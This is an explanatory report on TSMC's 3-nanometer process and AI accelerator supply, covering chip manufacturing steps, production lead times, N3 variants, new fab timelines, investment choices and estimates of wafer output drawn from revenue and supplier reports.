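# 3-Nanometer Chip Fabs and the Supply of AI Accelerators

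## What a 3-nanometer chip is and how it becomes an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs; others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. During 2026, all the main accelerator families have been moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, called N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes TSMC's limited N3 capacity as one of the biggest constraints on the supply of AI computing power.

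N3 began as a process for phones and PCs, and TSMC has earned revenue from it since 2023. In the second quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 30% of the company's wafer revenue, compared with 33% for the older 5-nanometer process and 3% for the newer 2-nanometer one, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Across all its processes, TSMC earned 66% of its revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, and 22% from smartphones.

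### Wafers, dies and nodes

Chips are made on a wafer, a 300-millimeter disc of very pure silicon. A chip factory, or fab, repeats one circuit pattern across the disc, and each rectangle of finished circuitry is a die. A wafer can hold hundreds of thousands of dies if they are tiny and simple. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a study by the consulting firm BCG and the US chip industry's trade association, SIA, estimates that the count can be as low as a hundred for the large processors in computers and phones. Accelerator dies are larger still, and Epoch AI, in the methodology behind its estimates of chip components, uses a figure of only dozens of usable dies per wafer. Some dies have defects, and the share that works is called the yield.

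A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC is the foundry for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, none of which runs a fab for its own accelerators.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The name once referred to the size of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. BCG and SIA point out that it now covers a combination of smaller features, new circuit architectures and new manufacturing methods. Neighboring gates are 45 nanometers apart on the first version of TSMC's N3, according to *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022), compared with 51 nanometers on the 5-nanometer node, N5. The "3" therefore means that the process comes after the "5" and is not a measurement of anything on the chip. Each manufacturer also picks its own names. Samsung's and TSMC's 3-nanometer processes are different technologies,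 and a company that switches between them has to redo much of its design.

### From a design to a working accelerator

Engineers first write an abstract model of the circuit's logic. Specialized software helps them translate it into a physical layout, which they simulate and check before fabrication begins. They design for a specific node from the start, because the foundry supplies a process design kit containing the rules for that node. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes these stages. Nvidia and AMD design their own accelerators. Google works with Broadcom on the TPU, and Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, has had help on Trainium from firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

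The layout then goes onto photomasks, plates that work somewhat like stencils. To make the chip, the fab repeats a cycle of steps, with variations. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the photomask's pattern onto the resist, and developing the resist opens gaps in it. Chemicals or gases etch away the material under the gaps. The fab washes off the remaining resist and starts on the next film. At some points it also implants impurities such as boron, which change how the silicon conducts, or polishes the surface flat. The early passes form the transistors, and the later ones add the metal wiring above them.

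BCG and SIA count between 400 and 1,400 steps in all, depending on the product. A defect in an early step wastes all the work that follows, so the fab inspects wafers along the way. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it.

After the last layer, technicians at the chip manufacturer or a specialist contractor test the dies and cut the wafer apart. A logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, is of little use alone because it needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory dies and running vertical connections through them.

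Packaging joins the logic dies to the memory stacks. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. A failed package can ruin good logic dies and expensive memory. Manufacturers put the packages through a final round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, then mount them on circuit boards, build the boards into servers, and install the servers in data center racks.

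### How long production takes

No one source covers the whole chain, so the durations have to come from several.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A year or longer | IAPS, from conversations with people who know the work |
| Wafer fabrication on an advanced process | 14–20 weeks | BCG and SIA, for the whole industry in 2021 |
| Wafer testing and cutting | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | About 8 weeks | Epoch AI |

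Epoch AI also counts backward from an accelerator's sale to work out which quarter its components were used in. It assumes that TSMC finished the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale (range 8 to 14), and that the memory and the packaging line were put to use about 8 weeks before it. These lags overlap, so they should not be added together. Memory enters the package when packaging begins, and the two extra weeks for logic cover testing and cutting.

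The 10 weeks for logic start when the wafer is complete, so fabrication time is additional. The best general estimate is 14 to 20 weeks, from BCG and SIA, who put the average across all chips at about 12. Their study predates N3 production, but the limited evidence on N3 also suggests a long fabrication time. In October 2021, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put fabrication at about three months on N5 and much longer on N3. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had just told investors that production starting in the second half of 2022 would bring revenue only in early 2023 because the wafers took so long to finish. Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting for machines, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, so fabrication time probably depends on how busy the fab is as well as on the number of steps.

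Fabrication takes 14 to 20 weeks and the path to sale takes another 10, for a total of 24 to 30 weeks. A blank wafer that enters the fab on January 1 would become a sold accelerator between mid-June and the end of July. Using the lowest and highest values in Epoch AI's range for logic widens the total to 22 to 34 weeks.

We can roughly check the total against a July 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that restarting the supply chain for the H20, an older accelerator, would take nine months, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). That is longer than the total, as one would expect if a restart also requires finding capacity and ordering parts. Either way, starting more wafers would not increase accelerator supply for about half a year, even if the fab has room for them.

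### Fins and nanosheets

Samsung reached the 3-nanometer label first. On June 30, 2022, it announced initial production on a process with a new kind of transistor, called gate-all-around (Samsung, 2022).

A transistor is a switch that uses a voltage on its gate to control the current through a channel. In a FinFET, the standard design of the preceding nodes, the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which gives it better control and lets the transistor run at a lower voltage. Samsung's version uses flat, wide channels called nanosheets. Designers can make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power, whereas they can widen a FinFET's channel only by adding whole fins. Samsung claimed that its 3-nanometer process offered up to 45% less power, 23% more performance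 and 16% less area than its 5-nanometer process.

TSMC kept fins for N3 and switched to nanosheets one node later, at 2 nanometers, which it says entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. The more conservative choice did not hurt TSMC commercially. Samsung started 3-nanometer production half a year earlier but won almost none of the accelerator business.

### N3B, N3E and N3P

TSMC (2022) announced volume production "with good yields" on December 29, 2022. It advertised up to 1.6 times the logic density of N5 and 30–35% less power at the same speed. A week earlier, Patel and Ahmad had written in SemiAnalysis that this first version, now usually called N3B, had poor yields, and that they expected few customers for it beyond Apple. TSMC was already preparing a version with looser dimensions, which makes their account more believable than TSMC's.

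N3B's problems came largely from printing. Some of its lines are so close together that one EUV exposure cannot separate them, so the fab splits the pattern between two masks and prints the layer in two passes. This technique, called double patterning, adds cost, time and opportunities for error. N3B needed about 25 EUV layers, almost twice as many as N5. For the next version, N3E, TSMC spaced the features slightly further apart and returned to single exposures for the contacts and the lowest metal layers, which reduced the number of EUV layers to 19. Yield improved, and power and performance stayed about the same.

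TSMC gave up some density in exchange, most visibly in SRAM, the fast memory on the logic die. An SRAM cell is only 5% smaller on N3B than on N5, and on N3E it is the same size as on N5. The advertised density gain of 1.6 times applies only to logic, as TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* also stressed. For a chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuitry, Patel and Ahmad put the overall gain at 1.3 times.

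They also estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer. A typical design fit 1.3 times as many transistors in the same area, so it got about 4% fewer transistors per dollar (1.3 / 1.35 = 0.96). Even the densest logic, which fit 1.56 times as many, got only about 15% more per dollar, which they called the weakest improvement of any major node in more than 50 years.

N3B and N3E have incompatible design rules, so a company with circuit blocks for N3B had to implement them again for N3E. Many suppliers of such blocks skipped N3B. Most customers adopted N3E, which followed in the second half of 2023.

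N3P was a far easier step because it is an optical shrink of N3E. The fab prints the same design slightly smaller, and the design rules carry over. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025) reports 5% more speed, or 5–10% less power, and 4% more transistors in the same area. N3P was in production by then, and TSMC described its yields as comparable to N3E's. Another variant, N3X, is for processors with very high clock speeds.

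### Why accelerators came later than phones

Apple put N3 chips into its top iPhones in 2023. Nvidia's first N3 accelerator generation, Rubin, arrived only in 2026, although Google and AMD began using N3 for accelerators somewhat earlier. Nvidia built Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, on an improved version of N5, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* had called it likely that Blackwell would use N3.

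Die size explains part of the delay. If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. If a young process has, for illustration, 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a phone processor of 1 square centimeter yields 82% and an accelerator die of 8 square centimeters yields 20%. Halving the defects raises those yields to 90% and 45%. Designers can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the faulty parts, but a company with a large die still gains much more from waiting for the process to mature.

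Transistors were also no cheaper on N3, so firms had little to gain from moving to it early. Patel and Ahmad predicted that many would stay on the N5 family for a long time, and TSMC kept improving that family with variants that could reuse existing designs.

A designer who skipped N3B and waited for N3E to reach volume production, in late 2023, still had a year or more of design work ahead, followed by about half a year of manufacturing, so the chip would be ready in 2025 at the earliest. Google's seventh-generation TPU, made on N3E, was in production that year.

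By 2026, N3 had been in production for several years, and N3P offered a small improvement under design rules that designers already knew. Saving power had also become more important, because a single accelerator now draws around 1,000 watts. TSMC says N3E uses over 30% less power than N5.

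## How a 3-nanometer fab is built and brought to full output

Accelerators moved to N3 when TSMC would normally have stopped adding capacity for it. Orders then exceeded what its fabs could make, and the company cannot catch up quickly because new capacity takes years. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, chief executive C.C. Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp from first production to planned output, or three to five years in total. In July he gave a figure of five to seven years, but that includes developing a new process, so the shorter figure applies to N3, which already exists.

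### From a forecast to full output

Building a fab starts with a forecast of demand. TSMC estimates how large markets such as AI will become and what its customers plan to make. Customers now begin working with it at least two to three years ahead, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (January 2026), so it knows a good deal about their future products.

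However, the customers' forecasts add up to too high a number. Wei said in July that he believed each forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are aggressive by profession. Competition probably inflates the total further. If three chip designers each plan to win half of the same market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it.

TSMC therefore also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies, and looks at their finances. By July it was checking the buildings and racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect data center construction and power supply in the United States, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese report and transcript of that month's earnings call.

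A fab then needs a site with permits, water and a lot of electricity. Wei said in January that he worried about having enough power in Taiwan to expand. A new 2-nanometer fab in the city of Tainan shows how long it can take to secure land. The city had already planned an industrial zone and taken it through review by the interior ministry when TSMC's construction team visited the mayor at the end of 2025. The city could hand over the land within three months, and the two sides signed a contract in June 2026, according to *台積電宣布台南再建3奈米廠 南市府承諾加速行政程序、完善產業配套* (蔡, 2026). This account comes from city officials, who have an interest in making the process look fast. Even so, about half a year passed between the visit and the contract, with much of the preparation already done.

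Next, builders put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, where the machines will stand. Its air must be filtered constantly because a speck of dust can ruin a die, and its floor must barely vibrate. Pipes and ducts around it carry very pure water, gases, chemicals and exhaust. A large fab is built in phases, each with its own cleanroom, so TSMC can install machines in one phase while builders work on another.

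*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covered about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or roughly 22 months, to go from the start of construction to production, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. The study's average for the United States was 736 days, according to TrendForce. It makes sense that Wei's estimate is longer, because these counts leave out the time before construction starts and many of the fabs were much simpler than an N3 fab.

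Exyte, a company that builds fabs, estimates a much larger difference between countries, with a fab taking about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. These estimates include permits and design. Exyte blames the difference on slow permits and on American crews not building around the clock.

TSMC orders the machines, called tools, long before the cleanroom is ready. Once they arrive, technicians connect them to power, gases, water and exhaust, and calibrate them. This work takes a large part of the total time. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was finished by mid-January 2026, and TSMC now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, at least 17 months later.

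Part of that time goes to qualification. Engineers run test wafers through individual tools and then through the whole process, and compare the results with wafers from an existing fab. Customers also test chips from the new fab before accepting them. Volume production then begins, but at first the fab makes only part of its planned output. During the ramp, more tools arrive, staff gain experience, and the number of defects falls. In January 2026, Wei described the defect density at Arizona's first fab, which entered volume production in late 2024, as almost equal to Taiwan's.

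### The plan for new N3 fabs

TSMC plans to open four more N3 fabs by the end of 2028.

| Fab | Start of volume production | How the plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | Announced in April 2026; on schedule in October |
| Second fab in Arizona, US | Third quarter of 2027 | Moved forward to the second half of 2027 in January; N3 confirmed in April; date moved forward again in October |
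| Further fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Second fab in Kumamoto, Japan | 2028 | Under construction in January with no process chosen; N3 chosen in April |

TSMC made the biggest change in April, when it presented the first Tainan fab and those in Arizona and Kumamoto as a single global plan for N3. In July it repeated the plan without new dates. The additional $100 billion it announced for Arizona that month is for packaging and for 2-nanometer and newer processes, so it adds no N3 capacity. In October TSMC added the further Tainan fab and moved Arizona's date slightly forward. Liu took the additional fab as a sign that TSMC is confident AI demand will last for years (*TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*).

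Kumamoto's schedule fits Wei's figure of two to three years, since builders had started work there by January 2026. TSMC announced the first Tainan fab only 8 to 15 months before production, which is too little time to build on an empty site. The company must have started work well before April, or be putting N3 into a building intended for another process. The other Tainan fab is due to start production 14 to 21 months after its announcement. That is possible by Exyte's estimate for Taiwan, but such a short schedule again suggests that TSMC had a site ready.

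These dates mark the start of production, and a wafer takes about 24 to 30 weeks to become a sold accelerator, as the previous section worked out. The first accelerators from the new Tainan fab would therefore reach customers between mid-June 2027 and late January 2028. With a ramp of one to two years, the fab would reach full output between early 2028 and mid-2029. The new fabs can add nothing to accelerator supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the October call.

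### Why TSMC does not usually expand an older node

In the past, TSMC set a capacity target for each node and stopped adding capacity once it reached the target. Wei said the company was making an exception for N3 because of AI demand. He did not explain the old practice, but the reason seems fairly clear. Makers of expensive phones move to a newer node every few years. If a fab takes three to five years to reach full output, one that TSMC starts after a node has peaked may open just as those customers are leaving.

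A new N3 fab also starts with the full cost of its tools to recover. TSMC spreads that cost over several years. In April, a Bank of America analyst noted that this period would end for some N3 equipment by 2027, and TSMC finance chief Wendell Huang replied that margins on earlier nodes were generally very high from that point on.

Accelerators weaken this argument because they move to a new node years after phones do. N3 brought in 24% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, almost four years after production began. TSMC also expects orders for car chips and HBM base dies, the logic dies at the bottom of the memory stacks. But when the Bank of America analyst asked which applications justified the new fabs, Wei named only high-performance computing and AI.

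N3 also has to compete for space with the 2-nanometer process, N2. TSMC gives its newest node priority on land in Taiwan, because engineers ramping a new process need to work closely with the research teams there. It is ramping N2 in several phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and 张 reports that it expects to more than double the N2 family's annual capacity in 2027. It has also begun preparing capacity for the next node, A14, due in 2028. The priority given to newer nodes may be one reason two of the three N3 fabs in the April plan are abroad, alongside the political reasons covered in a later section. The additional Tainan fab departs more from TSMC's usual practice than the other two, because it uses Taiwanese land for a node that will be more than five years old when the fab opens.

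In the short run, N3 would be the more profitable use of that land. TSMC said in January that capacity for 1,000 wafers per month costs substantially more on N2. In April it forecast that N3's margin would rise above the company average in the second half of 2026, and in July it expected the N2 ramp to lower the company's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the same period. But if TSMC built only N3, it would have too little N2 capacity when its customers moved to that node. N2 capacity can also serve AI, since accelerator designers want it for later generations.

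### Why more money would not help before 2028

TSMC held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, about twice its investment budget for the year. In the third quarter, its operations brought in NT$920 billion, and it invested NT$443 billion.

TSMC lacks finished cleanroom space. Tools cannot work without it, and a building that TSMC pays for today will not be ready for years. In April, a JPMorgan analyst said cleanroom space seemed to be a constraint and asked whether TSMC would build more of it in advance. Wei did not dispute that it was a constraint, and said the company was speeding up both cleanroom construction and tool purchases.

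Other steps TSMC has taken suggest that it is short of cleanroom space. It is closing two old fabs that use smaller wafers, one 6-inch and one 8-inch, and plans to use the space to support leading-edge products. In October it was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, on the condition that TSMC ran the plant.

It is harder to tell how much the supply of tools limits TSMC as well. In July, TSMC said it did not foresee "any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans because it works with toolmakers well in advance. In October, Huang acknowledged that tool supply was tight but again stressed early planning. Both statements can be true, since a company that ordered early can keep to its schedule in a tight market. TSMC kept or moved up all its N3 dates in October, which supports this reading. But the July statement was too sweeping, since Wei mentioned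 a shortage of chip testers on the same call.

Tight tool supply probably matters most for any capacity TSMC wants to add beyond its plan. A Morgan Stanley analyst noted in July that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028, too late for the fabs opening in 2027.

TSMC invested $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, a total of $40.6 billion. To reach its budget of $60–64 billion for the year, it has to spend another $19.4–23.4 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than in any of the previous three. This is possible because payments for fabs are uneven. If TSMC falls well short, late tool deliveries would be one likely explanation.

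### Faster ways to get more N3 wafers

Until the new fabs open, TSMC has to get more N3 wafers from its existing fabs. It is converting N5 tools in Tainan to N3, sharing capacity among N7 (its 7-nanometer process), N5 and N3, and trying to raise the output of every fab.

Converting N5 lines to N3 is probably the most productive of these, but it also reduces the output of other products the most. The two processes are similar enough for TSMC to reuse many N5 tools, but each converted line leaves less capacity for N5 wafers. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use an improved version of N5, so some of the extra N3 capacity for new accelerators may come at the expense of older ones.

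TSMC also gives up more than one N5 wafer for each N3E wafer it gains. N3E needs 19 EUV layers, and N5 needs about 13, judging by the comparison with N3B in the previous section. If the EUV machines were the only limit, a line that prints 100 N5 wafers could print only about 70 N3E wafers (13 / 19 = 0.68). The real ratio also depends on the other tools, and TSMC has to requalify a converted line before it can sell wafers from it.

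Revenue is a rough measure of how far this has gone. The table shows each node's share of wafer revenue multiplied by TSMC's total revenue. This overstates the amounts somewhat, because the total also includes packaging and other services, but the growth rates should be about right.

| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | $9.4 billion | $15.4 billion | 63% |
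| N5 | $11.8 billion | $13.1 billion | 11% |
| N7 | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion | About zero |
| TSMC in total | $33.7 billion | $46.7 billion | 39% |

N3 revenue grew by almost two thirds in three quarters without any of the four new fabs. Some of that growth probably came from changes in prices and product mix, and some may have come from N3 lines that TSMC had planned earlier and was still filling. But N5's slow growth is what one would expect if TSMC were taking tools away from it.

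Sharing capacity between nodes is more flexible. A fab can keep a production line on its old process and send N3 wafers there for particular steps. For example, the upper wiring layers of a chip have larger features than the transistors, so an older machine may be able to print them. TSMC has described capacity sharing only in outline. It uses machine time that N5 or N7 wafers could have used and requires extra handling. Because N7 revenue is flat, N7 lines may have the most spare time.

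TSMC can also get more wafers from the same tools, without taking capacity from other products, by shortening a step or reducing repairs or idle time. Wei said in January that AI had helped make TSMC's fabs more productive, and that a gain of 1% or 2% was free to the company. Based on N3's third-quarter revenue, that gain would be worth at most $150–310 million.

Filling a machine's idle time makes wafers wait longer. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. Raising u from 90% to 95% increases this ratio from 9 to 19, so the wait more than doubles. A real fab has many machines and can schedule work more cleverly, but using the last few percent of capacity still tends to add a lot of waiting time. Making a step faster shortens the queue.

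### Did TSMC invest too late?

In January, TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026. In April it expected to be near the top of that range, and in July it raised the budget to $60–64 billion, which it kept in October. About 70–80% of the budget goes to advanced processes, and most of the rest to specialty processes, packaging, testing and photomasks. Wei attributed the July increase mainly to demand and partly to higher tool prices, so part of the additional $8 billion buys no additional capacity.

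TSMC appears to have increased its investment late. It invested $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three years, so it averaged $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. Spending fell to about $30 billion in 2023 and stayed there in 2024, before rising to $40.9 billion in 2025. TSMC spent less in 2023 and 2024 although the AI boom had already begun and a fab has to be under construction by then to open in 2026.

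TSMC's forecasts were also too low. In January it expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%, but it raised that to slightly above 40% in July and about 44% in October. It also forecast in January that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high fifties percentage a year until 2029, and by July it considered that too low. By contrast, its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박. Leading-edge capacity grew faster. A Goldman Sachs analyst cited a TSMC chart showing combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and Wei replied that the figure was now higher.

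TSMC has good reason to be cautious, because it must commit money to a fab years before it knows what demand will be, and the fab stays on its books long after a boom ends. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning customers and cloud companies before he was satisfied.

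The slower spending of 2023 and 2024 also followed a period of heavy investment. In 2021, TSMC had announced a plan to invest $100 billion over three years. Its markets outside AI then weakened, and they recovered only mildly in 2025. Even in that year, accelerators brought in less than a fifth of its revenue. Worries about a bust also persist. Asian chip stocks fell sharply on the day of the October call, partly because investors doubted that AI companies could keep financing their data centers.

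However, TSMC loses more by building too much than by building too little. Excess capacity would leave it paying for idle fabs, while in a shortage its fabs stay full and its customers sell fewer accelerators. Its gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. The main danger for TSMC in a shortage is that customers switch to Samsung or Intel, which Wei says would take them years. TSMC is therefore likely to build less than its customers want, even if its forecasts are good.

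TSMC's record 2026 budget of $60–64 billion fits this pattern. In 2025, TSMC had $122 billion in revenue and invested 34% of it in new capacity. If revenue grows 44% in 2026, to about $176 billion, the budget would be 34–36% of revenue.

With hindsight, TSMC invested too little in 2023 and 2024. I think it is harder to call this a mistake given what TSMC knew then, because AI was still a small part of its business and the rest was weak. The case for calling it a mistake is stronger for 2025, when AI demand was robust all year, but TSMC did not announce a larger plan for N3 until April 2026. More spending in 2026 cannot make up for that soon. Analysts on average expect TSMC to invest $75 billion in 2027, according to 张, but a fab started that year would open in 2029 or 2030.

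## Estimating how many wafers and accelerators are made

TSMC publishes its revenue from N3 but not the number of N3 wafers it sells. Its only wafer count covers all its processes, some of them more than two decades old. It shipped 4.174 million wafers in the first quarter of 2026, with smaller wafers converted to their 300-millimeter equivalent (TSMC, 2026). The average wafer brought in about $7,300, while an N3 wafer costs around $20,000.

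Outsiders estimate N3 output either by dividing N3 revenue by a likely price per wafer or by using figures that TSMC's suppliers give reporters. The two methods gave similar results until mid-2026, but in the third quarter the revenue method gave far more wafers than would be possible if the suppliers' figures were right. Converting wafer counts into accelerator counts is even harder, and public estimates of how many Nvidia GPUs fit on a wafer differ by a factor of two to four.

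### Dividing revenue by the price of a wafer

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of N3 wafers by dividing TSMC's quarterly N3 revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000. It compares the results with SemiAnalysis's estimates of N3 shipments. The last column below shows the wafer price at which the two counts would match.

| 2025 | N3 wafer revenue | Wafers, Epoch AI | Wafers, SemiAnalysis | Price that would match |
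|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second quarter | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third quarter | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth quarter | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |
| Full year | $25.55 billion | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 | $21,600 |

Epoch AI's total for the year is 8% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch suggests that its fixed price may be the reason, since the real average depends on the mix of N3 versions and customers and on the terms of each contract. An average price of $21,600, which is within Epoch's range, would remove the difference. But the price needed to match SemiAnalysis's count rises and falls from quarter to quarter, and contract prices are unlikely to do that, so some of the difference is probably error in one count or the other. Only paying clients can see SemiAnalysis's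 foundry model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also starts from TSMC's revenue. If it does, the agreement between the two totals is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

The revenue figures are reliable because they come from TSMC, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the price per wafer. Revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 implies 364,000 wafers at $22,000 each, or 471,000 at $17,000. Epoch uses a price of about $19,000 when it estimates the cost of making accelerators, which would give 422,000. Its published figures for global 3-nanometer output are also about 11% higher than those in the table, because it assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity and adds the other 10%.

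Revenue depends on what TSMC shipped, which can be less than its fabs could have made. N3 revenue fell by 19%, from $6.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $4.87 billion in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC's N3 capacity surely did not fall by that much. Phone makers were still its main N3 customers, and they usually order less after the holiday season.

### What suppliers tell reporters

TSMC shares its expansion plans with suppliers so they can prepare, and some suppliers talk to the press. 정 (2026), in a Korean article drawing on Taiwan's *United Daily News*, puts N3 output at 120,000–130,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025. Output was due to reach 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027.

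TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites an August report from another Taiwanese newspaper, *Economic Daily News*. The newspaper's sources gave a figure of nearly 150,000 wafers per month for the first half of 2026 and expected 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter, two to three months sooner than the market had thought. The technology news site TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Icsmart, gives a higher figure of 160,000–175,000 for the second quarter.

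All of these figures come from unnamed sources. The two Taiwanese newspapers belong to the same media group, so the figure of 180,000 may have come from one source rather than two. The articles also use different measures, with TrendForce reporting wafer starts, TechNode capacity, and 정 output. These can differ a lot in a fab that is growing quickly, because a wafer started today leaves the fab three to five months later.

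The table compares the suppliers' figures with revenue. For the first half of 2026, it uses the N3 revenue in TSMC's financial statements (2026), which was NT$246 billion ($7.8 billion) in the first quarter and NT$321 billion ($10.1 billion) in the second. The dollar amounts use the average exchange rate in TSMC's second-quarter results (2026), about NT$31.6 to the dollar.

| Quarter | N3 wafer revenue | Wafers per month at $20,000 | Suppliers' figures, per month |
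|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $8.0 billion | 133,000 | 120,000–130,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $7.8 billion | 130,000 | Nearly 150,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $10.1 billion | 169,000 | Nearly 150,000, or 160,000–175,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $13.1 billion | 218,000 | Up to 180,000 |

The revenue-based estimates are at first close to the reported figures. For the first half of 2026, revenue implies an average of 149,000 wafers per month, almost exactly the figure in *Economic Daily News*. TechNode's range for the second quarter is also consistent with the revenue-based estimate.

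### The gap in the third quarter of 2026

TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter, and N3 brought in 33% of its wafer revenue, according to 张. TSMC also sells packaging, photomasks and other services, so the calculation has to remove those first. Wafers brought in 84.5% of revenue in the second quarter, and Epoch's figures for late 2025 imply about 85%. Using 85% for the third quarter gives:

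- N3 revenue: $46.7 billion × 0.85 × 0.33 = $13.1 billion
- N3 wafers in the quarter: $13.1 billion / $20,000 = 655,000
- N3 wafers per month: 655,000 / 3 = 218,000

The previous section's rougher figure of $15.4 billion, which included the other services, would have implied 257,000 wafers per month.

Even 218,000 is 21% more than the 180,000 that suppliers expected, and they didn't expect that many until the start of the next quarter. A higher price would shrink the gap.

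| Average price | Wafers per month | Compared with 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 218,000 | 21% more |
| $22,000 | 198,000 | 10% more |
| $23,000 | 190,000 | 5% more |
| $24,300 | 180,000 | Equal |

A price of $23,000 is possible, since TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. Output would still be 5% above the reported capacity of 180,000 wafers per month. That is also possible, because nameplate capacity is a planning figure that a fab can exceed with the measures described in the previous section. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's N3 lines to run at more than 100% of nameplate in the second half of the year. The two figures can therefore be reconciled, but only if nearly all customers paid the full increase from the start of the quarter. If the average price rose by only 5%, to $21,000, output would have been 208,000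 wafers per month, or 16% above the reported capacity.

The share of revenue that comes from wafers matters less. If packaging had grown so fast that wafers brought in only 80% of the total, the estimate at $20,000 would still be 205,000.

Timing may explain some of the gap. N3 revenue rose by 68% between the first and third quarters, much faster than TSMC can add machines, and some wafers that the fabs worked on in the spring may have shipped in the summer. Adding the three quarters together smooths this out and gives N3 revenue of about $31 billion. If TSMC made 150,000 wafers per month in the first half and 175,000 per month in the third quarter, it made 1.43 million in total, at an average price of about $21,800. That price is within Epoch AI's range without assuming a price increase. Epoch AI also has more confidence in its annual estimates than in its quarterly ones.

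TSMC's inventory only weakly supports the timing explanation. It fell from 87 to 82 days' worth in the third quarter, which the company attributed to higher wafer shipments. But TSMC's production costs rose by about 22% in the same period, so the value of the inventory must have grown by roughly 15%. N3 stocks could still have shrunk if the company was building up stocks of 2-nanometer wafers.

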